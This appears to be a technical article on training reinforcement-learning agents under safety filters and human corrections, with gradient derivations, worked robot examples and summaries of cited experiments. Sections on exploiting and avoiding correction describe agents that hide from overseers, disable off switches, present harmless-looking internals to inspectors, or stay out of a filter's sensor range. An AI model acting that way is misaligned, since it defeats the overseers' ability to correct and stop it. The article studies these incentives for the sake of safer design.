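# Training a learner through its overseer's corrections or around them

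## Where a correction can sit in training

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by trial and error. The machine tries something, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to do more of what scored well. Outside a simulator, some trials would break equipment or hurt people, so engineers often place an overseer between the learner and the world. The overseer may be a program that swaps dangerous commands for safe ones, a fixed rule, or a person who can take the controls. A *correction* is any change the overseer makes to the learner's action before the action takes effect, including stopping it. The *corrector* is whatever makes the change.

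A good corrector prevents immediate bad outcomes, but it also changes the experience the learner trains on, which may change how the learner acts later. This effect depends largely on whether the training procedure treats the correction as the last step of the learner's own decision, as part of the outside world, or as something that never happened.

### A robot with a speed cap

Suppose a delivery robot drives along hospital corridors, and its software reads the sensors and picks a speed several times a second. A filter between the software and the motors caps the speed at 1 metre per second whenever a person is near. The cap lowers a speed of 1.6 to 1.0 and leaves 0.7 unchanged.

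Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary for such a system. At each step the learner (or *agent*) observes a *state* $s$: here, where the robot is, where it is going and who is nearby. It then chooses an *action* $a$, the speed. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy* $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers are written $\theta$. The environment responds with a new state $s'$ and a *reward* $r$. Suppose the robot's reward is minus one for every second until it delivers its load. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

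$$g_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, written $J$.

Waiting for a delivery to finish before judging each choice of speed is impractical, so most methods also learn a *critic*, which estimates the return that follows. One kind of critic, $v(s)$, rates a state. Another, $q(s,a)$, rates taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, $A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$, is how much better the action is than what the policy usually gets from that state. Training typically moves $q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma\, q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted rating of the next action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The choice of $a'$ matters a great deal when a corrector is present.

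### Two ways to improve a policy

To improve the policy, the training procedure needs a gradient, the direction in which to shift $\theta$ so that $J$ rises. There are two common ways to get one.

The older way works by sampling. The policy draws its actions with some randomness, and the update uses

$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

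The method tries speeds scattered around the current favourite, then makes those that did better than expected more probable and those that did worse less probable, in proportion to how far each result differed from the expectation. It differentiates only the policy's own probability of choosing the action, so everything between the action and the reward can stay a black box. REINFORCE and PPO, two widely used algorithms, work this way.

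The other way differentiates the critic. For a policy that picks one definite action in each state,

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\big].$$

The update starts from the speed the policy picks, uses the critic to compute whether going slightly faster would raise or lower the expected return, and shifts $\theta$ to move the speed in the direction that raises it. The algorithms TD3 and SAC both do this, SAC with a policy that keeps some randomness. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, call this the *pathwise* gradient.

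In a comparison on a toy problem, each method had to move a bell-shaped distribution uphill on a two-dimensional test function. The sampling estimate had high variance and sometimes failed to reach the top, while the pathwise estimates moved steadily. But steady movement helps only if the slope is right, so the pathwise method needs either the true slope or an accurate learned one.

A sampling update doesn't need a gradient from the filter that applies the corrections. A pathwise update needs gradients along the whole path from $\theta$ to the return, which runs through the filter, so either the filter must supply a gradient or the critic must learn the filter's effect from data.

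### Three setups

We can write the correction as a map $\Phi$ that takes the state $s$ and the *proposed action* $a$ and returns the *executed action* $\Phi(s,a)$. For the robot, $\Phi(s,a) = \min(a, 1)$ near a person and $\Phi(s,a) = a$ when nobody is around.

Filters differ in what they put in place of a bad proposal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes projection, which picks the safe action closest to the proposal, from replacement, which substitutes something that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. The speed cap is a projection. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls an ideal corrector a perfect filter. It ensures that every executed action is safe and leaves proposals that were already safe unchanged.

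A correction can depend on the learner's whole policy, not only on the action it proposes now. For example, a supervisor might inspect the network or run the policy in a simulator before deciding what to correct. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) allows for corrections of this kind.

With the map in hand, the setups are easy to state. In *environment-side correction* the filter belongs to the world. Oh and colleagues define a new environment in which proposing $a$ has the consequences of executing $\Phi(s,a)$:

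$$P_\Phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \Phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\Phi(s,a) = r(s,\Phi(s,a)).$$

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains in that environment. The critic rates proposals, including unsafe ones, and must learn from experience what the filter does to them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this safe environment RL (SE-RL). A current example is *FAITH* (2026), where PPO maximises the return of the filtered system.

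In *policy-side correction* (safe policy RL, or SP-RL), the filter is the policy's last layer. The learner consists of both the network and the filter, its output is always safe, and the critic rates only executed actions. Gradients pass back through the filter into the network.

In *correction-blind learning*, the corrector still intervenes, but the update is computed as if the learner's future choices would take effect unchanged. The idea goes back to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, which its designers did not intend. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that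 acts as if it will never be interrupted again. A later section covers their formal version of this, safe interruptibility.

Environment-side and correction-blind learning can produce opposite behaviour, though both are sometimes described as training "around" the corrector because neither sends a gradient through it. For example, the hospital robot might have a top speed of 2 metres per second and a choice of two routes. The short corridor is 20 metres long and full of people, so the filter limits the robot to 1 metre per second and the trip takes 20 seconds. The long corridor is 30 metres long and empty, so the trip takes 15 seconds. An environment-side learner knows nothing about the filter's code, but it learns that the short corridor is slow whatever speed it proposes, so it takes the long one. A correction-blind learner evaluates the short corridor as if the trip would take 10 seconds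 at full speed, so it keeps choosing that route even though the filter slows it down and the trip takes 20 seconds. The filter must occasionally allow full speed there during training, or this learner has no data on how valuable full speed is in that corridor. A policy-side learner also takes the long corridor, because its critic estimates future value using the speeds the motors will actually receive.

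A learner can still learn about an opaque correction, and a very small change to the training data can decide whether it does. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ignores corrections when its training data record the executed actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the data instead record the action the learner chose before it was modified, the correction becomes part of how the environment responds, and the same algorithm learns to account for it. This works only when the correction depends on what the learner would do in the current state, not when the supervisor judges its whole policy.

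### Four separate choices

The setups are bundles. Underneath them are four choices that a designer can make more or less independently.

One question is whether the correction's derivative enters the update. It does in policy-side training with a pathwise gradient, where the chain rule gives the slope of the executed action with respect to $\theta$ as $\nabla_a\Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)$. For the speed cap, the filter's factor $\nabla_a\Phi$ is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. If the robot proposes 1.6 near a person, the update from that moment is zero, even if the best speed there was 0.8. Filters that solve an optimisation problem have derivatives that take more work to compute, and the next section covers them. Policy-side training doesn't always use the filter's derivative; for randomly drawn actions, Markgraf and colleagues use a gradient estimate in which it doesn't appear.

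Then there is the matter of which action goes into the training data, and which one stands in for $a'$ when the critic values the future. The usual combinations are these:

| Setup | Action stored for this step | Next action used to value the future |
|---|---|---|
| Environment-side | Proposed | Proposed, rated with its correction included |
| Policy-side | Executed | Executed, meaning the next proposal after correction |
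| Correction-blind | Executed | The learner's own choice, rated as if it took effect |

Storing the executed action is therefore not enough to make a learner blind. For Krasowski and colleagues, which action to store depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Storing the proposal suits methods that learn from their current policy's own choices. Storing the executed action credits the right action for the result but gives the learner an action its policy didn't pick, which methods that reuse old data tolerate better. Storing the executed action is also common when the corrector is a person. In *BEE* (2026), a system for training robots with human help, the operator's correction overrides the policy and enters the data as the executed action. A second buffer keeps an extra copy of the corrected stretches as demonstrations and supplies half of every training batch.

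A designer can also penalise corrections. Markgraf and colleagues subtract $w\lVert a - \Phi(s,a)\rVert^2$ from the reward, so the penalty grows with the square of the change. A proposal of 1.6 cut to 1.0 incurs a penalty of $0.36w$, and a proposal of 3.0 cut to 1.0 incurs $4w$. Without the penalty, both earn the same reward because both come out as 1.0. The literature calls this *action aliasing*, which a later section discusses. When a human makes the correction, there may be no sensible distance to measure, so the penalty applies to the intervention itself. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps leading up to a human takeover, most heavily the last one, and stops after a set number of takeovers per episode so that the penalty doesn't overwhelm the task reward. RLIF, an earlier method summarised in *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives a negative reward when an intervention begins. *FAITH* adds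 no safety term to the task reward. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, a penalty improved training. But this sort of penalty rewards the learner for reducing corrections by any means. A driving agent would lower its penalty by driving sensibly, but also by driving where the filter's sensors don't reach.

The last choice is whether the corrector stays in place after training. Oh and colleagues prove that with a perfect filter, a policy that is near-optimal in the filtered environment is also near-optimal among all safe policies. This guarantee requires the policy to run through the same filter at deployment. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with a filter but no safety term in its reward performed well while the filter was active and degraded markedly without it.

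### Anticipating, exploiting and avoiding

A learner that takes corrections into account can do so in more than one way, and the differences matter for safety.

A learner *anticipates* a correction when its choice takes into account that the correction will come. The robot that takes the long corridor anticipates the cap. A robot also anticipates a correction when it slows down before reaching a group of people so that the filter never has to brake it hard. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats anticipation as a goal of training. In that paper, a robot that practises with the filter it will later run with learns to "cooperate with the filter", using tactics that don't trigger needless overrides.

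A learner *exploits* a correction when it gains from it. In the mild form, the learner simply relies on being corrected. If corrections carry no penalty, the hospital robot can propose top speed everywhere and let the filter slow it down, which causes no problems until somebody removes the filter. In the less innocent form, the learner shapes its proposals so that the corrector does something that benefits it. For example, if a fail-safe responds to any reckless command by driving the robot to its charging dock, a robot low on battery benefits from proposing something reckless.

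A learner *avoids* correction when it acts to make corrections less frequent or less constraining, so that it keeps reward they would have taken away. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to do this. A learner has an *adversarial state incentive* if it has reason to steer towards situations where corrections constrain it less, for instance by hiding from its overseer or disabling an off switch beforehand. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it has reason to shape its present action, or the policy itself, so that the corrector lets it through. For example, it might propose a speed just under the cap, or its network might develop inner workings that look harmless to an inspector but are not.

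"Adversarial" is a strong word for some of these cases. The robot in the long corridor prefers it only because the filter binds less there, which fits the definition of an adversarial state incentive, but the hospital would probably welcome that preference. The warehouse robot that stays indoors responds to the same kind of incentive, and its designers would count that as a failure. The cases differ in whether the correction reflects something true about the task. People in a corridor are a real reason to go another way, and they will still be there when training ends. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the designers don't consider the rainy-day shutdowns part of the task. The return doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of correction, so the designer has to build in the distinction through the choices above.

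## Sending the gradient through the correction

A pathwise update through a filter needs the filter's derivative. For the robot's speed cap, the derivative follows directly from the rule, but many filters have no rule that simple. A drone's safe set can constrain four motor commands jointly, in which case the filter runs a numerical solver to find the nearest safe combination. The solver's output still has a derivative almost everywhere, and computing it requires solving one extra system of linear equations.

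### Projection as an optimisation problem

Write $a$ for the proposal and $u$ for the executed action. A projection filter executes the solution of

$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_u \tfrac12\lVert u-a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gu \le h.$$

Each row of $G$, with the matching entry of $h$, sets one limit on the action, and both can change with the state. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear limits like these is a *quadratic program*, or QP.

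If the proposal is safe, then $u=a$. Otherwise $u$ sits on the boundary of the safe set and one or more limits hold it there. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this balance. They give each limit $i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, which measures how hard the limit pushes:

$$u - a + G^\top\lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(G_i u - h_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The first equation means that the displacement from $a$ to $u$ comes entirely from the limits' pushes. The second means that a limit pushes only if $u$ touches it.

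Now shift the proposal by a tiny amount $da$ and require both conditions to keep holding. The executed action shifts by $du$ and the multipliers by $d\lambda$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & G^\top \\ D(\lambda)G & D(Gu-h)\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} du \\ d\lambda\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} da \\ 0\end{bmatrix},$$

where $D(\cdot)$ puts a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. For a limit that pushes, the gap $G_iu-h_i$ is zero, so its row reduces to $G_i\,du=0$. The executed action can slide along that limit but can't move off it. For a limit that $u$ doesn't touch, $\lambda_i$ is zero, so $d\lambda_i=0$ and the limit drops out. If $G_A$ holds the rows of the limits that push, the solution is

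$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = I - G_A^\top\,(G_AG_A^\top)^{-1}G_A.$$

This matrix is the Jacobian of the correction. It removes the part of a small change that points towards or away from the active limits and keeps the part that runs along them.

The method fails when the proposal lies exactly on the boundary. In that case $u$ is at the limit but the limit does not change it, so the limit's row in the system is all zeros and the equations have no unique solution. Such proposals are rare, but software still has to return some gradient for them.

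### A worked example

Suppose an action has two coordinates and the safe set contains every action whose first coordinate is at most 1. There is a single limit, with $G=(1\;\;0)$ and $h=1$. The learner proposes $(3, 0.5)$ and the filter executes $(1, 0.5)$. The first KKT condition gives $\lambda=2$, which is how far the filter moved the proposal. The linear system becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\2&0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}du_1\\du_2\\d\lambda\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}da_1\\da_2\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

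The bottom row forces $du_1=0$ and the middle row gives $du_2=da_2$, so the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$.

Let the critic's value for an executed action be $-(u_1-0.5)^2-(u_2-2)^2$. The best action is $(0.5, 2)$, which is safe. At $(1, 0.5)$ the gradient of the value is $(-1, 3)$, so lowering the first coordinate of the executed action and raising the second would increase its value. The learner receives only $(0, 3)$, the gradient after it is multiplied by the Jacobian.

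Training on this state therefore raises the second coordinate to 2 and leaves the first at 3. The learner then proposes $(3,2)$, the filter executes $(1,2)$, and the value settles at $-0.25$, although 0 was available. The gradient is correct, because the filter turns both 2.9 and 3.1 into 1, so a tiny change to the first coordinate has no effect. A large change, from 3 to 0.5, would help, but gradients only measure the effect of tiny changes.

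The missing component matters here because the better action lies inside the safe set. If the value had peaked at $u_1=5$, the missing component would have pointed further out, where the filter cancels every move anyway. A real network uses the same weights in many states, so updates from other states might bring the first coordinate below 1, where the full gradient returns. But this state's own gradient does not push it there.

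### Differentiating the answer and skipping the solver's steps

A solver reaches its answer through many small steps. One way to differentiate it, called *unrolling*, is to record every step and backpropagate through the recording. *Alternating Differentiation for Optimization Layers* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) argues against unrolling because the computer has to keep every intermediate result in memory and because constraints make the individual steps require a lot of computation.

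The KKT derivation does without the steps. It uses only equations that hold at the answer, so it doesn't matter which solver found it or how long that took. The general rule behind this is the implicit function theorem. If the equations $F(a,u)=0$ determine $u$, and the matrix $\partial F/\partial u$ is invertible, then

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

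*Implicitly Defined Layers in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses the theorem to build network layers from any suitable system of equations, with a QP as one case. For a projection, $u$ is the executed action together with its multipliers.

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) brought the method into deep learning by making a QP a layer that can sit anywhere in a network. It differentiates the inequality constraints directly, whereas earlier work in machine learning had mostly handled equality constraints or replaced the inequalities with a smooth barrier. Backpropagation needs only the Jacobian multiplied by an incoming gradient, which OptNet computes by solving one transposed linear system, without building the Jacobian. The solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix while solving the QP, so the backward pass adds almost no computation. It also solved batches of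 small problems on a graphics processor (GPU) more than 100 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX. A network with an OptNet layer learned 4×4 sudoku from solved puzzles without being given the rules.

OptNet's users had to rewrite their problems by hand into one fixed form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) automated this step with a library called cvxpylayers. A user writes a convex problem in ordinary notation, and the software translates it into a standard form, solves it and translates the answer back. Both translations are linear maps plus constants, so the chain rule runs through all three stages. Where the derivative doesn't exist, the library returns a least-squares solution of the singular system as a heuristic substitute. A filter designer could therefore write a safe set in a few lines of code and get a gradient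 through the correction.

Since then, work has mostly focused on speed and wider classes of problem. Sun and colleagues split the problem into alternating pieces and get the same gradient in time that grows with the cube of the number of variables, rather than the cube of variables plus constraints, as with the full KKT system. Healey, Nobel and Boyd (2025), in *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program*, cover problems whose constraints can be curved, such as a cap on the length of a force vector. *GPU-accelerated Quadratic Conic Solvers* introduced CuClarabel, a GPU solver for the same class. It is now one of two GPU options in version 1.0 of the cvxpylayers library, according to CVXPYlayers' *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU*. Recent solvers also differ in how they treat the singular points. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026)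 removes the singular direction before solving when the solution lies on the boundary of a curved constraint. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *CuPIQP*, keep small numbers on the matrix's diagonal so that it is always invertible, which makes the gradient slightly approximate.

Song and colleagues also measured how long each part of training took. They tuned a quadrotor's controller by differentiating through 40 successive rounds of QPs per update, which cut its average position error from 187 to 55 millimetres. Training with five solver variants gave nearly identical learning curves, so the choice of solver affected little besides speed. Finding the solutions took 60–94% of the training time, and with their own solver the backward pass took about 5–6%. A projection filter has to find the solution whether or not a gradient then passes through it.

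### Masking a list of options

Projection needs a distance between actions. A program that picks moves in a game only has a list of options, so the corrector crosses off the forbidden entries and the policy chooses among the remaining ones. The network gives each option $i$ a score $z_i$, called a *logit*. With $\nu_i=1$ for an allowed option and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked probabilities are

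$$\pi'(i\mid s) = \frac{\nu_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j \nu_j\,e^{z_j}}.$$

A forbidden option gets probability zero, and the probabilities of the allowed options sum to one. The forbidden option's score has no effect on the result, so the gradient with respect to that score is zero.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a case with four equally scored options and a reward of 1. Without a mask, each option has probability 0.25, and drawing the first one produces the gradient $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$ on the scores. If the third option is masked, the gradient becomes $(0.67, -0.33, 0, -0.33)$. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, with derivatives of 1 and 0 respectively.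 The ones and zeros on the Jacobian's diagonal in the worked example arise in the same way.

But the zero gradient does less harm under a mask than in the projection example, where it kept training from moving a bad proposal toward a better safe one. Each allowed option still has its own adjustable score, so training can raise any of those scores, and the masked option's frozen score has no effect as long as the mask stays on.

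Huang and Ontañón also tested leaving the mask out of the update. Their "naive" version draws moves from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. The task was to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with four runs per setting. On the largest map, correct masking solved the task after 18% of the training steps and the naive version after 49%, with final returns of 40 and 38.5. On the smallest map, the naive version was also slower to solve the task but reached a higher final return, about 60 against 40. Dropping the mask entirely and penalizing the learner for invalid moves did far worse, with a best return of 0.5 on the largest map.

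*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results of training without a mask to shared weights. In a game where the player walks down a corridor to a staircase, "descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. The network represents the staircase with similar features, so the score falls there too, before the player has ever reached it. For networks whose scores are linear in shared features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates the probability of descending at the staircase is at most $e^{-K_T}/n$, where $n$ is the number of options and $K_T$ grows with every update. The proof assumes that useless actions are always worse than the best valid one and that the features at the two places stay correlated.

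A mask prevents this by stopping all updates on forbidden options. For the same reason, the network gets no signal about which options are forbidden where. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that an allowed option's score drops when it turns out badly, while a forbidden option's score isn't lowered. Forbidden options can therefore end up with higher raw scores than allowed ones, which matters if somebody later removes the mask.

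### The correct gradient for a projected policy

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that training a policy without any filter and adding the projection afterwards may give a suboptimal result, because the safe action nearest to the best action isn't always the best safe action.

Take a robot with two driven wheels whose left motor is overheating, so the filter caps the left wheel's speed $u_1$ at 1. The robot should drive fast and straight, and the value of an action is

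$$q(u) = -(u_1-3)^2 - 4(u_2-u_1)^2.$$

Without the cap, the best action is $(3,3)$. Projection turns it into $(1,3)$, which makes the robot spin and has a value of $-20$. The best safe action is $(1,1)$, with a value of $-4$.

For Q-learning, which picks the action its critic rates highest, Gros and colleagues recommend searching the safe set for the highest-rated action instead of projecting. In the wheel example, that search finds $(1,1)$ directly. They expect how much worse the projected version performs to depend on the problem, but they didn't investigate this in practice.

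For a policy that outputs one definite action, they keep the projection and correct the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_u q(s,u)\big|_{u=\Phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))}\; M(s)\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\Big], \qquad M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1}N^\top.$$

The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the active limits. $H$ is the identity matrix plus a term for the limits' curvature. With straight limits, $H=I$, so $M=NN^\top$, which is the Jacobian from the KKT derivation written another way. Curved limits weaken the gradient further. For example, if the safe set is a disc and the proposal lies three radii from its centre, $M$ removes the outward component as before and also shrinks the component along the edge to a third of its size. The formula requires independent active limits and a projection with a well-defined minimum. As in all policy-side training, the critic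 rates executed actions.

Leaving $M$ out generally biases the gradient, and in the wheel example it reverses the gradient's sign. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, currently 3, which it sends to both wheels as their speed. The filter executes $(1,3)$, where the slope of the value is $(20,-16)$. Without $M$ the components add up to $+4$, so training raises $\theta$ and the robot spins faster. This happens at every $\theta$ above 1. With $M$ the 20 disappears, since the left wheel won't turn any faster. The remaining $-16$ lowers $\theta$, and training settles at 1, where the robot drives straight.

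Random policies pose a different difficulty. The sampling update needs the log-probability of the action, but the projection moves every unsafe proposal onto the boundary, and many different proposals can land on the same point. The executed actions therefore have no ordinary probability density there. Gros and colleagues prove that the update can avoid that density:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A(s,\Phi(s,a))\big].$$

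The first factor, called the *score*, uses the proposal before projection, while the advantage uses the projected action. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps nearby proposals distinct. The density of the executed action is the proposal's density times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or squeezes space. That factor doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient of the log density. The result for the real projection follows as the approximation approaches it.

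This formula doesn't contain the filter's Jacobian. An environment-side learner that uses a sampling method computes the same update, because the advantage of a proposal in the filtered environment is the advantage of the action the filter executes. Randomness can also help the learner escape the trap in the first worked example. If the first coordinate varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, about one proposal in 44 falls below 1, and those proposals show that actions inside the safe set do better.

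The safe set may be hard to write down, since a harmless action now can make harm unavoidable later. Gros and colleagues therefore extend their results to filters that plan ahead under worst-case assumptions, a technique called robust model predictive control. The result for random policies still holds if the planner's own cost doesn't depend on $\theta$. In their one simulation of this setup, a system learns to lower its cost while staying inside a circle. They didn't run an uncorrected learner for comparison, so the evidence for the bias is mathematical.

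### Gradients through the simulator as well

So far the slope of the value has come from a learned critic. Some physics simulators are themselves differentiable, so backpropagation can run from the reward through the simulated motion to the action. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, place a filter, which they call a safeguard, inside such a system. For one step, the gradient that reaches the proposal is

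$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial s'}{\partial u}\Big)\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}.$$

Both routes from the action to the reward pass through the last factor, the safeguard's Jacobian. If this Jacobian removes a direction from the gradient, the simulator can't restore it. Gradients through long simulations tend to vanish or explode, so the learning algorithm, SHAC, differentiates through the simulation for a fixed number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the remaining return.

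Walter and colleagues require a safeguard to make every action safe and to have at least a generalised derivative everywhere, which rules out sudden jumps. Ideally, it would also be smooth, intervene rarely, compute quickly and have a full-rank Jacobian, which loses no direction of the gradient. Projection onto the nearest safe action, which they call *boundary projection*, intervenes only when necessary and is fairly quick to compute. But they prove that its Jacobian loses at least one direction whenever it changes an action.

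Their alternative, the *ray mask*, pulls each proposal in a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. Suppose an action is a single number between $-3$ and 3, and the safe range runs from $-1$ to 1. The linear ray mask divides every proposal by 3. Its slope is one third everywhere, so a weakened gradient always gets through. However, the mask also changes proposals that were already safe, turning 0.9 into 0.3, so it isn't a perfect filter.

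Walter and colleagues trained each version ten times on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, and running a household's battery and heat pump cheaply. Average returns with SHAC were as follows, where closer to zero is better and the averages leave out runs that got stuck:

| Task | No safeguard | Boundary projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 (1 stuck) | −8 (2 stuck) | −8 (0 stuck) |
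| Quadrotor | −157 (0 stuck) | −333 (0 stuck) | −251 (0 stuck) |
| Household energy | −114,164 (1 stuck) | −89,167 (0 stuck) | −8,793 (0 stuck) |

The quadrotor results match the worked example. The best actions in that task are mostly safe, so boundary projection removes the gradient component that would lead the learner back into the safe set. The ray mask keeps that component and did better. The pendulum's action is a single number, so boundary projection erases the whole gradient whenever it intervenes. Walter and colleagues attribute the stuck runs to this, although one run in ten also got stuck without any safeguard. Both safeguards helped in the energy task, perhaps because weaker gradients steadied the learning in a noisy environment. But SHAC was a poor fit for that task, where PPO reached about −2,700 without a safeguard.

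Walter and colleagues then tried three repairs. One adds a correction penalty, $c\lVert u-a\rVert^2$, to the training loss. In the worked example, the learner would receive $(-4c, 3)$ instead of $(0,3)$, which moves the first coordinate back towards 1. The penalty's gradient shrinks as the proposal nears the boundary, so some randomness is needed to move the proposal across, after which the true gradient moves it to 0.5. With this penalty, boundary projection performed on par with unsafeguarded training, though one pendulum run still got stuck, possibly because the penalty coefficient was too small. All the other training settings had been tuned for the version without a safeguard, which makes the result somewhat more impressive.

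Another repair, called *passthrough*, keeps the ray mask but replaces its Jacobian with the identity matrix during the backward pass, as though the mask had changed nothing. If the best action is safe, the gradient still points in the right direction. If the best action is unsafe, training settles where the line from the centre to that action crosses the boundary of the safe set, which generally isn't the best safe point. Passthrough closed the gap on the quadrotor, but two pendulum runs, one quadrotor run and two energy runs got stuck.

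The last repair replaces the mask with a *hyperbolic* ray mask, which bends the map so that safe proposals move less and unsafe ones land close to the boundary. In the one-number example, 0.9 becomes about 0.72. But the slope at a proposal of 3 drops to about 0.01, so very little gradient remains. On its own, this mask did worse than expected on the balancing tasks. Combined with the penalty, it gave the best quadrotor result, and no run got stuck on any task.

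All of these safeguards slowed training. On the pendulum, SHAC took about 5 times as long with boundary projection and 10 times as long with the ray mask, which here had to approximate the centre of the safe set at every step. PPO, which doesn't differentiate the safeguard, still took 4.5 and 8 times as long, so most of the extra time goes into finding the safe action. A faster solver than the general-purpose one used here would reduce it.

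## Treating the correction as part of the environment

PPO trained through the safeguards in the previous section without differentiating any of them. A learner that improves by trial and error doesn't need a model of how its actions produce results, so an engineer can make the filter part of the environment. The learner then discovers the filter's effects by acting, as it does with friction.

### The filtered decision process

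In the filtered environment, the learner proposes an action and observes only the next state and the reward, not whether the overseer corrected the action.

Standard algorithms are built for a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a world in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action and don't change over time. If the original world is an MDP and the filter looks only at the current state and proposal, the filtered world is also an MDP, so Q-learning, PPO or SAC can run in it without code changes. Suppose instead that the hospital robot's cap drops to 0.5 metres per second for a minute after every near miss. The same state and proposal can then have different results, so the filtered world is an MDP only if the state includes the time since the last near miss.

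Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early formal version. Their learner sees a simulated world through images. An object detector locates the hazards, and a monitor derived from a machine-checked proof classifies each proposed action as safe or unsafe. If the action is unsafe, a wrapper around the environment draws a replacement at random from the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The wrapped environment has the transition probabilities

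$$T'(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} T(s' \mid s,u) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the reward changes in the same way. Hunt and colleagues prove that a safe policy behaves identically in the two worlds. They also prove that every policy in the wrapped world matches some safe policy in the original, which one obtains by spreading the probability of the unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones. The best policy in the wrapped world therefore earns as much as the best safe policy in the original.

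They chose a random replacement because a fixed one makes an unsafe proposal indistinguishable from the safe action that replaces it, so the learner has no reason to stop proposing it. They expected the extra variance to discourage unsafe proposals, but the lower average return seems a better explanation. If the three safe actions in some state are worth 2, 5 and 8, an unsafe proposal is worth 5 on average, so a learner that maximises expected return will propose the action worth 8 instead.

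On four small visual tasks, PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training without the wrapper and none with it. Final rewards were about equal on three of the tasks. On the fourth, which was to follow another car at a set distance, PPO scored 967 with the wrapper and 529 without it.

### Adapting to a filter without its derivative

The robot with the overheating left motor shows how trial and error can replace the filter's Jacobian. Its policy sends one speed $\theta$ to both wheels, and the filter caps the left wheel at 1. The value of the executed action is $-(u_1-3)^2-4(u_2-u_1)^2$.

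Suppose the policy samples speeds around $\theta = 3$. On one trial it proposes 2.8 and the filter executes $(1, 2.8)$, worth $-16.96$. On another it proposes 3.2 and the filter executes $(1, 3.2)$, worth $-23.36$. The lower speed did better, so a sampling update makes lower speeds more probable. The value fell by 6.4 over a speed difference of 0.4, a slope of $-16$, which matches the calculation with the filter's Jacobian. Each trial's value already includes the filter's effect along with the world's.

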